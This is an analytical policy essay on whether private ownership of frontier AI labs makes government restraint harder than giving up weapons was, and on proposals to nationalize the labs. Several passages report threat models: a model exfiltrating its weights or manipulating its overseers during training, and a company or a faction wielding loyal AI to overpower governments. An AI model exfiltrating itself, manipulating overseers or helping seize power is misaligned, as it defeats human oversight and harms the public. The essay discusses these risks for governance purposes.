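# Private AI companies and state weapons programs: does private ownership make national restraint harder?

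## State arsenals and private AI laboratories: what is being compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. In the United States a handful of private companies do nearly all of that work, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. "Private" here means only that the state does not own the company. Most of these companies, or their parent companies, are publicly traded.

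Some researchers and officials think that such models could help an attacker build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and that a government may one day have to slow or stop their development. Weapons programs are the obvious precedent. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and South Africa dismantled its six finished nuclear bombs about two decades later. Both decisions were weapons renunciation, in which a state gives up a class of weapons that it has or is developing. National restraint is broader and covers a state's decision to slow, limit or stop any technology within its jurisdiction, whoever owns it.

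Nixon and the South African government gave up weapons that their states owned, whereas frontier AI belongs to private companies. The AI policy researcher Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, described private development with very little government oversight as a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Telecommunications is a doubtful example, since AT&T, a private company, ran most of the American telephone network under public regulation for much of the twentieth century. To slow frontier AI, a government would need a legal lever, meaning a power in law to make a firm do or stop doing something. Whether this makes national restraint harder than it was for weapons, and by how much, is disputed.

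### The companies and their legal forms

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Such a company seeks profit, but its charter also names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh against shareholders' financial interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty to weigh this purpose lets directors give up some profit for the mission, but does not require them to halt a particular model.

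Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its market value was about $1.3 trillion at the close that day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, which has no listed shares yet. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready for a listing in 2027.

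The other three are part of larger listed businesses. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent. Meta trains its models in-house. SpaceX, the rocket company, bought xAI in 2026, and SpaceX shares have traded since 12 June (International Business Times UK, *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*). The Paypers' description of Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to list is therefore right only if it is limited to companies that do little else. The pattern extends to China, where Alibaba, a listed company, trains the Qwen models and DeepSeek grew out of an investment firm, High-Flyer.

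### Five points of comparison

In outline, a state weapons program and a frontier developer differ as follows.

| | State weapons program | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets | The government | The company, often with rented computers |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, through a budget | Customers and investors |
| Who employs the staff | The state or its contractors | The company |
| Who holds the information | The state, under secrecy law | The company, as trade secrets |
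| Whose order stops the work | The head of government's | The board's or chief executive's, unless the state has a legal lever |

The left-hand column leaves out a good deal of private business. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium for the first American bombs, and Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Under this arrangement, called contractor operation, a private firm runs a plant that the government owns. A weapons program could therefore have corporate managers and thousands of corporate employees while the government remained the owner. To shut a reactor, the government had to close its own property and end or change a contract. It might owe the contractor a fee, but not the value of the plant. From 1946, US law also reserved ownership of fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, to the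 government.

Ownership on the AI side is more divided than the table suggests. A developer owns its model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, but another company may own the machines. SpaceX's AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) attributes much of that to renting out computing capacity to customers including Anthropic and Alphabet. Both compete with SpaceX's own xAI. A government that wanted to stop a training run at Anthropic might therefore send its order to either Anthropic or the owner of the machines, and the two would have different reasons to resist or comply.

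The two cases differ more sharply in how they are funded. A weapons program earns no revenue and depends on public money, so a legislature can end it by refusing to fund it. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and much of it came from customers who use its models to write computer code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. OpenAI also earns most of its revenue from businesses. Weapons plants had defenders in the towns and congressional districts that depended on them economically, but no outside firm relied on their product for its daily work.

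Governments are also customers of AI companies, and they can stop buying. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding in procurement law that a supplier endangers government systems, and excluded it from government contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in court on 9 March. This account comes from Grogan (2026), *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a combative preprint whose thesis that the financing behind such companies was collapsing is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's November listing. On Grogan's reading, the government objected to a private company deciding, through its usage policies, what the state might do with its models. If so, officials were using their purchasing power to remove a company's limits on the state's use of AI, not to impose restraint. Anthropic's revenue that summer was twelve times the previous year's, which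 suggests that a government cannot stop a developer just by no longer buying from it, though the figures do not isolate what the dispute cost the company.

Weapons scientists worked for the government or its contractors, under security clearances that the government could withdraw. Those at Los Alamos held no stock in the bomb, and when a nuclear program closed, its scientists had no lawful domestic rival to join. AI researchers can move to a competitor, and many own part of the business. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent and the foundation 26 percent; OpenAI's *Our structure* lists current and former employees and other investors as holders of the remaining 47 percent. The Paypers reports that Anthropic's listing should make thousands of its current and former employees millionaires on paper. If the state ordered a halt, their savings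 would shrink.

Secrecy favored the government in weapons programs because officials decided who could know what. In frontier AI, the company learns what a model can do before the government does. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical government-run project, expects the technical staff who work directly with a model to be the first to notice that it has become dangerous. In a private laboratory, those staff report to the company. An executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 temporarily gave the government some of this information. It required companies to notify the government of plans to train any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and to share the results of safety tests. The order did not prescribe particular tests or require companies to report particular capabilities, and the government revoked it in January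 2025.

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that because only a small number of firms build frontier systems, the law can keep track of the work without a massive increase in the state's own capacity. That seems right about who is doing the work, but less clearly right about what any one model can do, which a government would need to know before ordering a halt. Securities law helps a little. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to about 94 pages and include a warning that its models may act in unintended or autonomous ways. But the prospectus is written for investors, and a list of things that might go wrong is a poor substitute for test results.

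A president or prime minister can end a weapons program by giving an order through the chain of command. Officials may delay, but they work for the person who gives the order. At a frontier AI developer, the board and the chief executive hold the comparable authority, and outside investors have less of it than their money might suggest. At Anthropic, a trust of five people with no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors, and a company that the founders control holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other firms bought about $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, but those shares carry almost no voting rights. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

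On paper, then, both companies have people who could stop a training run even if most shareholders objected. None of these people takes orders from a president. A government needs a new statute or an existing power to overrule them, and the company can challenge the use of either in court, as Anthropic did in March.

### Training, internal use and release

A legal measure can stop different activities depending on whether it applies to a model's training, internal use or release. Training is the computation that produces the model's weights, and it often takes weeks or months. Internal use is anything the company's own staff do with the model, including research on the next one. Release means letting others use the model, either by selling access or by publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

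Product safety laws mostly apply at the point of sale, which may be too late for frontier AI. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model, and that insiders at the developer could misuse it. She also thinks that a sufficiently powerful model could do harm before its training ends, by copying its weights to outside computers, manipulating the people who oversee it, or speeding up AI research until nobody can follow what is happening. If she is right, a power to block sales would not prevent some of the gravest dangers.

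A ban on training has the opposite gap, because a developer could still use and sell its latest model, just as a government that halts plutonium production keeps its bombs. A ban on release would cut a company's sales at once, whereas the harm from a ban on training would probably grow as the company's existing models fell behind those of rivals abroad.

Lawmakers also have to decide what a rule should apply to. Many proposals regulate individual models, usually those above some threshold of computation. Ball objects that companies now adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and that such thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to a later round of training rather than to the large initial run. He would apply the rules to the company instead, so that they cover its research practices and every model it develops, for internal or public use. His own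 scheme is voluntary and has little to do with halting work. Developers who accept oversight by private certifiers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A halt that applies to the company can likewise cover all three stages at once, provided that the people and the work stay inside that company.

### Where the answers diverge

The comparison depends largely on why governments found it easy to give up certain weapons. It may have been easy because they owned the weapons, or because the weapons had little military use. If the second explanation is right, private ownership of AI matters less than it appears to, and restraint is difficult mainly because AI is valuable.

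A government also has to want restraint. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Officials who share that goal would not slow the laboratories down even if the government owned them.

If a government is willing to impose restraint, the practical questions are whether the legal powers it has, or could enact, cover training and internal use as well as release, how quickly officials could use them, and whether courts would make the government compensate companies for the work it stopped. Other questions are how well companies could use their money and customers to resist, and whether researchers left idle by an order could do the same work at another firm or in another country.

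## Two views: private ownership as an obstacle, and as no obstacle

### The case for an obstacle

Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons often cite private ownership as a main difference. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison listed it first. They wrote that governments led the development of nuclear technology but companies drive AI, and that as those companies compete and weigh risks against rewards, "national interests are certain to be underweighted."

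Shortly before leaving office, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned that AI was developing outside government and security clearances, in the hands of private companies with the power of nation-states, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, he called AI the first technology that has such profound security uses and that the government "really had very little to do with."

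None of the three concluded that a government could not control the companies. Kissinger and Allison wanted a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, which assumes the government can impose them. Sullivan wanted officials to work with the companies to protect the American lead. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concluded from private ownership only that more parties must take part in talks about the risks.

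Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, comes closer to an argument about restraint. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) he surveyed technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He thinks that three conditions made it easier for a country or an organization to hold back alone: a long development path with no profitable uses along the way, public aversion, and "strong single institutional 'ownership'" of the line of work. All three seem to him absent or weaker in the case of AI. (His survey also suggests that Sullivan exaggerated. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" before dropping it in the early 1990s.)

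Maas puts "ownership" in quotation marks, and he seems to mean that one institution controls the work, whoever holds legal title. A private monopoly would have that kind of ownership, while a government with two rival weapons agencies would not. Sullivan's 2026 article is similarly ambiguous, because he objects both that AI developers are private and that many of them compete. If the difficulty is the number of developers, merging the American laboratories into one private company would make restraint easier without public ownership.

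A full argument that private ownership is an obstacle has to be reconstructed from these remarks:

1. A government that gives up a weapon gives orders to its own agencies.
2. A government that slows frontier AI has to make private companies act. It must find legal authority, survive the companies' lawsuits, overcome an organized industry, and keep researchers from taking the work elsewhere.
3. Any of these steps can fail.
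4. Weapons renunciation therefore makes restraint of AI look easier than it would be.

Other writers make points that support parts of the second premise. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that governments "lack a monopoly on the chips, talent, and scientific knowhow" needed for advanced models. By their count, companies worldwide built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, and governments built two. They add that record investment gives companies more reason than ever to look for loopholes in government controls. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects regulation to fail for political reasons. "Everyone (politicians, voters, lobbyists, business, etc.) likes scientific research and technological development," he wrote, in a passage that Grace (2022) quotes and disputes in *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

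This report adds the steps about legal authority and lawsuits to what these writers say. Those steps rest on the fact that a company has property and procedural rights it can assert against the state, while a government department has few or none it can assert against the president.

### Cotra's argument that a company could outmatch governments

The reconstructed argument rests on the premise that a company will comply after losing in court because the state is stronger. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that this will always be true. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. That gap matters little now, but if AI systems came to speed up AI research enormously, each month would bring far more progress, and a lead of a few months would mean a much larger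 lead in capability. The leader might soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems, and too powerful for ordinary institutions to defend against.

Cotra describes two ways the company could then threaten the state. The police and the military might come to rely entirely on its AI for protection, while that AI was loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or the company might keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that posed a real threat to the US military.

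She would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside party would have to verify both. She also considers keeping several companies level, but worries that a tighter race would leave less time for safety work.

Cotra acknowledges that all of this depends on how fast AI speeds up its own development. She gives the runaway lead "a good chance" and calls the weapons scenario plausible. The company would also have to turn its lead into physical force before officials reacted, and until then a government could cut the power to a data center or arrest executives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of "nearly every country in the world." The United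 States may well be an exception, and its power over these companies matters most.

If Cotra is right, though, a government's power to restrain a company shrinks as the company's AI improves, whereas the difficulties with courts and lobbyists do not grow with the AI's abilities. Her remedies are legal duties, so they would have to be in force while the state could still enforce them. Private ownership may not be essential to the danger, since officials in charge of an equally advanced state laboratory could turn its AI against the rest of the government. One reader told Cotra that partial or full nationalization was more likely and would bring its own concentration of power.

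### The case that private ownership is no obstacle

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, concludes in a 2022 essay that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces working against those choices are "feebler than commonly thought." She lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but that safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and large parts of medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

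Her list shows that commercial value does not guarantee rapid development. It is weaker evidence about state power over companies, because it mixes laws with professional ethics and social stigma. For instance, the scientists who paused early recombinant DNA research organized the moratorium themselves. Most of her examples are also delays rather than halts, which matters less if a government only wants a delay.

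Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that companies in a race may each take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid, and that states exist partly to solve such problems. Governments already require detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial flight. Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed with dangerous AI until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. He is "comparatively optimistic" about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. He finds the harder questions at the international level, where no body has a national government's authority to set and enforce rules.

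Ball's argument, discussed earlier, that frontier developers are few and easy to identify supports this view. Klyman and Piliero's figure of 51 models from companies is compatible with his argument because it covers notable models worldwide, a much broader category than frontier AI in one country. Frontier training also depends on very large amounts of computing power from a narrow supply chain, which Carlsmith regards as a significant source of leverage.

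One could go further and argue that state ownership would be the greater obstacle, because a government can restrain a company more easily than it can restrain itself. As applied to AI, this argument is also a reconstruction. A secret state program has patrons in the military and can hide its work from outside critics, and judges are reluctant to interfere with it. Competitors, journalists and plaintiffs watch a private company, and its regulators do not depend on it for their own mission.

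Wilson and Richardson, in *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation*, describe regulation as the indirect way for a government to reach its objectives and public ownership as the direct way. But the direct way is not always more reliable. In the 1970s, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal examined what happens when one agency has to change another's behavior, in *Can the government regulate itself?* (National Affairs). According to Koppell's summary in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (1998), they argued that government cannot regulate itself.

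Konisky and Teodoro (2015) argue that a company complies when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of compliance, while a public agency has more reason to evade a rule or seek relief through political channels, and its regulator suffers politically for punishing another part of government. Teodoro and Konisky (2015) tested this on American pollution and drinking water rules. They report in *Environmental Regulation* that public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than similar private ones to be breaking clean air rules and 20 percent more likely to have committed high-priority violations. Regulators were 20 percent less likely to fine public violators than private ones. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones.

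Weapons plants fit the pattern. Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, say the Department of Energy's nuclear sites have the worst hazardous waste problems in the country.

These findings concern a regulator that has to make another agency comply. A president who wants to end a weapons program is in a stronger position. Teodoro and Konisky remark that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business, but a president and Congress could close a Navy program. The research is therefore evidence against putting AI in one government department and having another supervise it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a determined head of government could shut down a state laboratory.

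Private AI companies and state weapons programs also differ less in military backing than they once did. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" and has ordered faster but riskier ways of buying frontier technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A private laboratory that supplies the military may gain defenders there without becoming a state program.

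### Whether the obstacle argument is valid

The conclusion of the reconstructed argument does not follow from its premises. It compares restraining companies with restraining government agencies, but the premises describe only how efforts to restrain companies can fail. Agencies can also resist by delaying, concealing work or appealing to friends in the legislature. If they did so often enough, renouncing weapons was hard too, and the precedents do not make restraint look easier than it is. The argument needs a further premise, that orders to a government's own agencies fail less often than attempts to compel companies.

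A list of steps that can fail also doesn't show that failure is likely. If each of the four steps in the second premise had a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the government would complete all four about 66 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, it would do so about 96 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, and the steps are not independent. If Congress passed a law against certain training runs, the same vote would supply the legal authority and defeat the industry's lobbyists, and a clear statute would also improve the government's chances in court. If the government lost a lawsuit, it could try again using a different legal power.

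Some failures would also be partial. If a government halted a company's work and a tenth of the researchers moved abroad, the work might continue more slowly, which would give the government part of what it wanted.

To show that private ownership makes restraint harder, the argument also needs the premise that the two kinds of case are otherwise alike, and in particular that the weapons were not easier to give up because they had little military value. With both added premises, the argument is valid. Whether it is sound depends on the history, because both premises are claims about what happened when governments tried to restrain agencies and companies.

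### The will to restrain and the power to do it

A government has the will to restrain a technology when its authorized decision-makers have decided to accept the disadvantages of restraint, and the power to do so when it can carry out that decision. Private ownership could affect either, and when people disagree about how much it matters, often some are thinking of will and others of power.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rely on this distinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect advanced AI to cause human extinction unless the world changes course. They want governments to build an "Off Switch," the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI, for use "if and when there is sufficient political will." Building it in advance makes sense if political will can appear suddenly,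 for example after an accident, while laws and inspection systems take years to create.

Barnett and Scher also compare a future of light regulation, much like the present, with one in which the US government races to build advanced AI itself. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. Government control lowers their rating for misuse from high to low, but raises the one for war from medium to high. These ratings are their own judgments. They also identify a possibility that the obstacle argument leaves out, that by taking over a laboratory, a government might gain the power to stop it but lose the wish to.

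In September 2026 the House leaders disagreed about whether Congress should slow AI development. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wanted to but that "we cannot have a moratorium," because the United States would lose its edge to China, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. He did not claim that Congress lacked the authority to impose one. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called on Congress to act immediately to slow things down.

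Private money can also weaken a government's will to restrain AI companies. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a research and advocacy group, told NPR that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists." If he is right, part of the difficulty arises before there is any order to enforce. Lobbying mostly affects the will to restrain, whereas lawsuits, gaps in legal authority and departing researchers limit the government's power to do so. State weapons programs have lobbies too, so whether private ownership makes this problem worse depends on which lobby is stronger.

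### Ownership or military value

Kissinger and Allison also claim that no great power has ever given up developing a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. If that is right, a state's view of a technology's military value decides whether it will show restraint, and ownership looks secondary. Grace may allow the same explanation. Her list of slowed technologies includes nuclear and biological weapons, but she adds that "maybe these just aren't useful."

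Maas's research appears to count against Kissinger and Allison's claim, but the claim covers only great powers, and only technologies that those powers feared in a rival's hands, so a small state's abandoned bomb program cannot refute it. In a comment on the survey behind his article, Maas put the number of candidate cases at about 160 and warned that many needed much more study. The candidates include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states began or considered, and the radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned.

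Military value is also hard to judge after the fact. Maas observes that once a state has abandoned a technology, people tend to assume it was never viable. The same habit would make weapons that governments gave up seem less useful than they looked at the time. Restraint depends on the value officials saw when they decided, and for advanced AI that value could be very high. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that could override an enemy's cyber defenses and disable its command systems, but cautions that the nuclear analogy may exaggerate how immediate such effects would be.

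The two explanations make different predictions in only two of four possible situations.

| | Officials see little military value | Officials see great military value |
|---|---|---|
| The state owns the technology | Both explanations predict that restraint is feasible | Ownership: feasible. Military value: unlikely |
| Private companies own it | Ownership: difficult. Military value: feasible | Both explanations predict that restraint is difficult |

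Frontier AI is privately owned and officials value it highly, so either fact could explain difficulty in restraining it. A decision to scrap a state-owned weapon that generals considered useless would also fit both explanations. The most informative cases are weapons that a state owned and still valued when it gave them up, and private industries of little military importance that a government tried to close.

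## Should the state take over frontier AI first?

If private ownership makes frontier AI hard to restrain, a government could try to remove that obstacle through nationalization, the transfer of a private firm or its assets to state ownership. In 2024, mostly essayists discussed the idea, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. By June 2026, senior US officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares in them, as Dolan recounts in *Automatic for the people?*, a Reuters column.

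Some supporters of a takeover think the companies are too dangerous to leave in private hands. Opponents think a state in control of AI would be more dangerous, and some researchers add that the state might be less willing to stop.

### Forms of state control

People use the word "nationalization" for several arrangements. Under full nationalization, the government would own the companies, including their model weights, and employ their staff. The government could also concentrate frontier training in a single national project that it leads, built from scratch or assembled from existing laboratories. In a public-private partnership, companies would contribute money, staff and computers and share the profits, while the government made the main decisions. Under partial control, the companies would stay private, and the government would exercise control through shares, board seats or contracts.

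| Form | What the government could stop | What it could not stop without a further law |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | Training, internal use and release at every company it took over | Work at companies it left alone, or at new ones |
| Single government-led project | All three within the project | Private training outside the project |
| Public-private partnership | Training at the shared site, and other work that the agreement covers | Partners' separate work, and companies that stayed out |
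| Shares or contracts | Decisions over which it has a veto, and work it pays for | Everything else |

Buying a laboratory does not create a state monopoly, in which only the government may own or carry on an activity. Investors could fund a new company and hire the researchers who did not want to work for the state. Barnett and Scher therefore expect that a successful national project would have to prevent unauthorized AI development by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries.

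Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a way to do this without an explicit ban. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president the power to make companies accept contracts needed for national defense, and to control the distribution of the supplies involved. A government might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She warns that it is disputed whether a government could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reads the Act more narrowly, as mainly a power to make companies fill government orders first.

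Belfield thinks full nationalization is very unlikely, partly because the government would have to pay trillions of dollars or seize the companies against strong legal and political opposition. He prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies that would train frontier models at heavily secured sites. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the government is unlikely to consolidate an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants.

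Partial control is the only form the US government already practices in other industries. It took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and had acquired stakes in more than 20 companies by June 2026, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026). The Defense Department bought stakes in several suppliers without ever stating a legal basis (Press, 2026, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*).

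The terms of such a stake determine what officials could stop. OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. A stake of that size would not let the government outvote the other shareholders. A "golden share," which carries a veto over specified decisions, can confer more power than a much larger ordinary holding. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel while reviewing its merger with Nippon Steel, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. A similar share in a frontier developer could require government consent for large training runs.

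In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would give the state something closer to control. It would transfer half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading AI companies to a public fund, with voting rights and equal representation on their boards, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Half the votes can normally block a decision but not force one through, and restraint mostly requires blocking decisions. At Anthropic, the law would also have to override the voting powers of the trust and the founders' company.

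### What the advocates of 2026 wanted

Safety was only one of the reasons people gave for state ownership in 2026. Bernie Sanders wanted the public to share in AI profits and help direct the technology. President Trump, who said his economic views were not far from Sanders's, spoke of "a partnership with the American public." The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wanted models that serve democratic values rather than corporate profits. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes nationalization only if investors reject the companies. Anthropic's November listing makes that look unlikely for now.

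The journalist Spencer Ackerman set no such condition. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He pointed to an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and argued that people who keep building such a thing cannot be trusted with it. He also attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic under which regulators would block a model's release above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. (Ackerman describes the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people, a polemical account of a rule about when the state should intervene.)

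Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, and one pointed him to the large sums that France paid for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He called the matter "a sovereignty question" and named the Defense Production Act as the means. The Act may not go that far. The powers that Hastings-Woodhouse and Belfield describe would let a president direct a company's output and supplies, but neither describes a power to take the company itself. Confiscation also wouldn't by itself slow AI development, since a government could seize the laboratories and keep training at full speed.

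According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in March that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project," though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, has taken a less clear position on nationalization. In March he warned AI companies that they would bring it on themselves if they destroyed white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces. In June he told other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize," according to Fortune (2026).

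By September Karp was saying that nationalization might be necessary to deal with the technology's risks, along with civil and criminal liability for irresponsible developers, Mint reports. But in a CNBC interview that month he also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of inviting government involvement to shift their legal liabilities, for instance over copyright. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), which describes the interview, notes that Karp's book calls for a partnership between the state and the software industry. He also does business with both sides, so his remarks are weak evidence that a leading executive wants the state to own the laboratories.

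### The case against state control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization through share purchases or profit-sharing. He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide in advance which firms and technical approaches to support. He would address the risks through broad taxes or generally applicable regulations.

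Huddleston and DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, focus on abuse of power. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's own shares, and a procurement office might favor the company that the government partly owned. A president could press a company to serve political goals and claim to be protecting the public's investment. They also argue that a model's designers have a right to decide how it answers, and that a government with enough shareholder votes could limit criticism of itself or gain access to what users had typed.

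Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, add an example from the financial crisis. When the Treasury became General Motors' controlling shareholder and took a direct stake in Chrysler, both companies faced political lobbying over dealership and plant closures. This example bears on restraint more directly than most of their argument, because it suggests that public ownership gives opponents of a closure someone new to lobby.

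Other parts of the libertarian case carry less weight for anyone who wants AI slowed. If Thierer is right that government control would stifle innovation, a takeover would produce some restraint by accident. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argues that copying China's state-directed model would mean giving up the race before it ended. This argument assumes that the United States should be racing. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, also opposed federal stakes and called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Huddleston and DeHaven also want Congress to clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers over AI companies. Depending on where Congress drew those limits, it could become harder for a government to restrain the companies as well as to own them.

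Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by people very concerned about AI risk, reaches a similar conclusion about power without relying on libertarian premises. It argues that if one project replaced several, no rival would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct, and the project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. A small group inside the project could then use its AI to seize power, much as Cotra fears a company might. The note discusses checks and balances but argues that a project with enormous power probably would not keep respecting them. It concludes, with little confidence, that centralization would do more harm than good.

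### The motive to race

Government ownership could also make officials less willing to slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse expects an American project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries. A president who had justified a takeover on those grounds would find it awkward to stop partway. Forethought agrees that a pause could become politically harder, even if the project had increased the American lead. The American nuclear arsenal grew to tens of thousands of warheads under a state monopoly, so public ownership has not always restrained an arms race.

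The effect on the race with China is less certain. Forethought reasons that the larger the American lead, the more time the United States can spend on safety when the most dangerous systems are near. Pooling every company's computers in one project could increase that lead. But China might pool its own, try harder to steal the weights, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. Forethought is unsure of the net effect but suspects that the race would intensify.

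A single project would reduce racing among American companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete, and regulation could slow the companies even if they stayed separate. A merger would also remove some safety benefits of competition, which gives companies reason to scrutinize one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

Belfield shares the concern that a national project would have incentives to move fast and might provoke other states into racing. He adds that secrecy makes such fears worse. During the Cold War, it contributed to American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap," and to Soviet fears of falling behind on biological weapons. He argues for including allies partly for this reason, since a leader would find it harder to plan a surprise attack with them involved, and the project could show rivals some of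 the safety evidence it already had to share internally. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run jointly by governments, but most of it is unfinished work that Forethought does not plan to pursue.

### One project and one order to stop

Defenders of a single government project can reply that one decision would be enough to pause it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was pulling ahead. A government project could apply one set of thresholds to all the work, with no domestic competitor to exploit a pause.

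In her design, any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run through a single designated contact. They would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt. The data centers would have no connection to outside networks, so nobody could shut the computers down remotely, and the president's order would go through the same contact.

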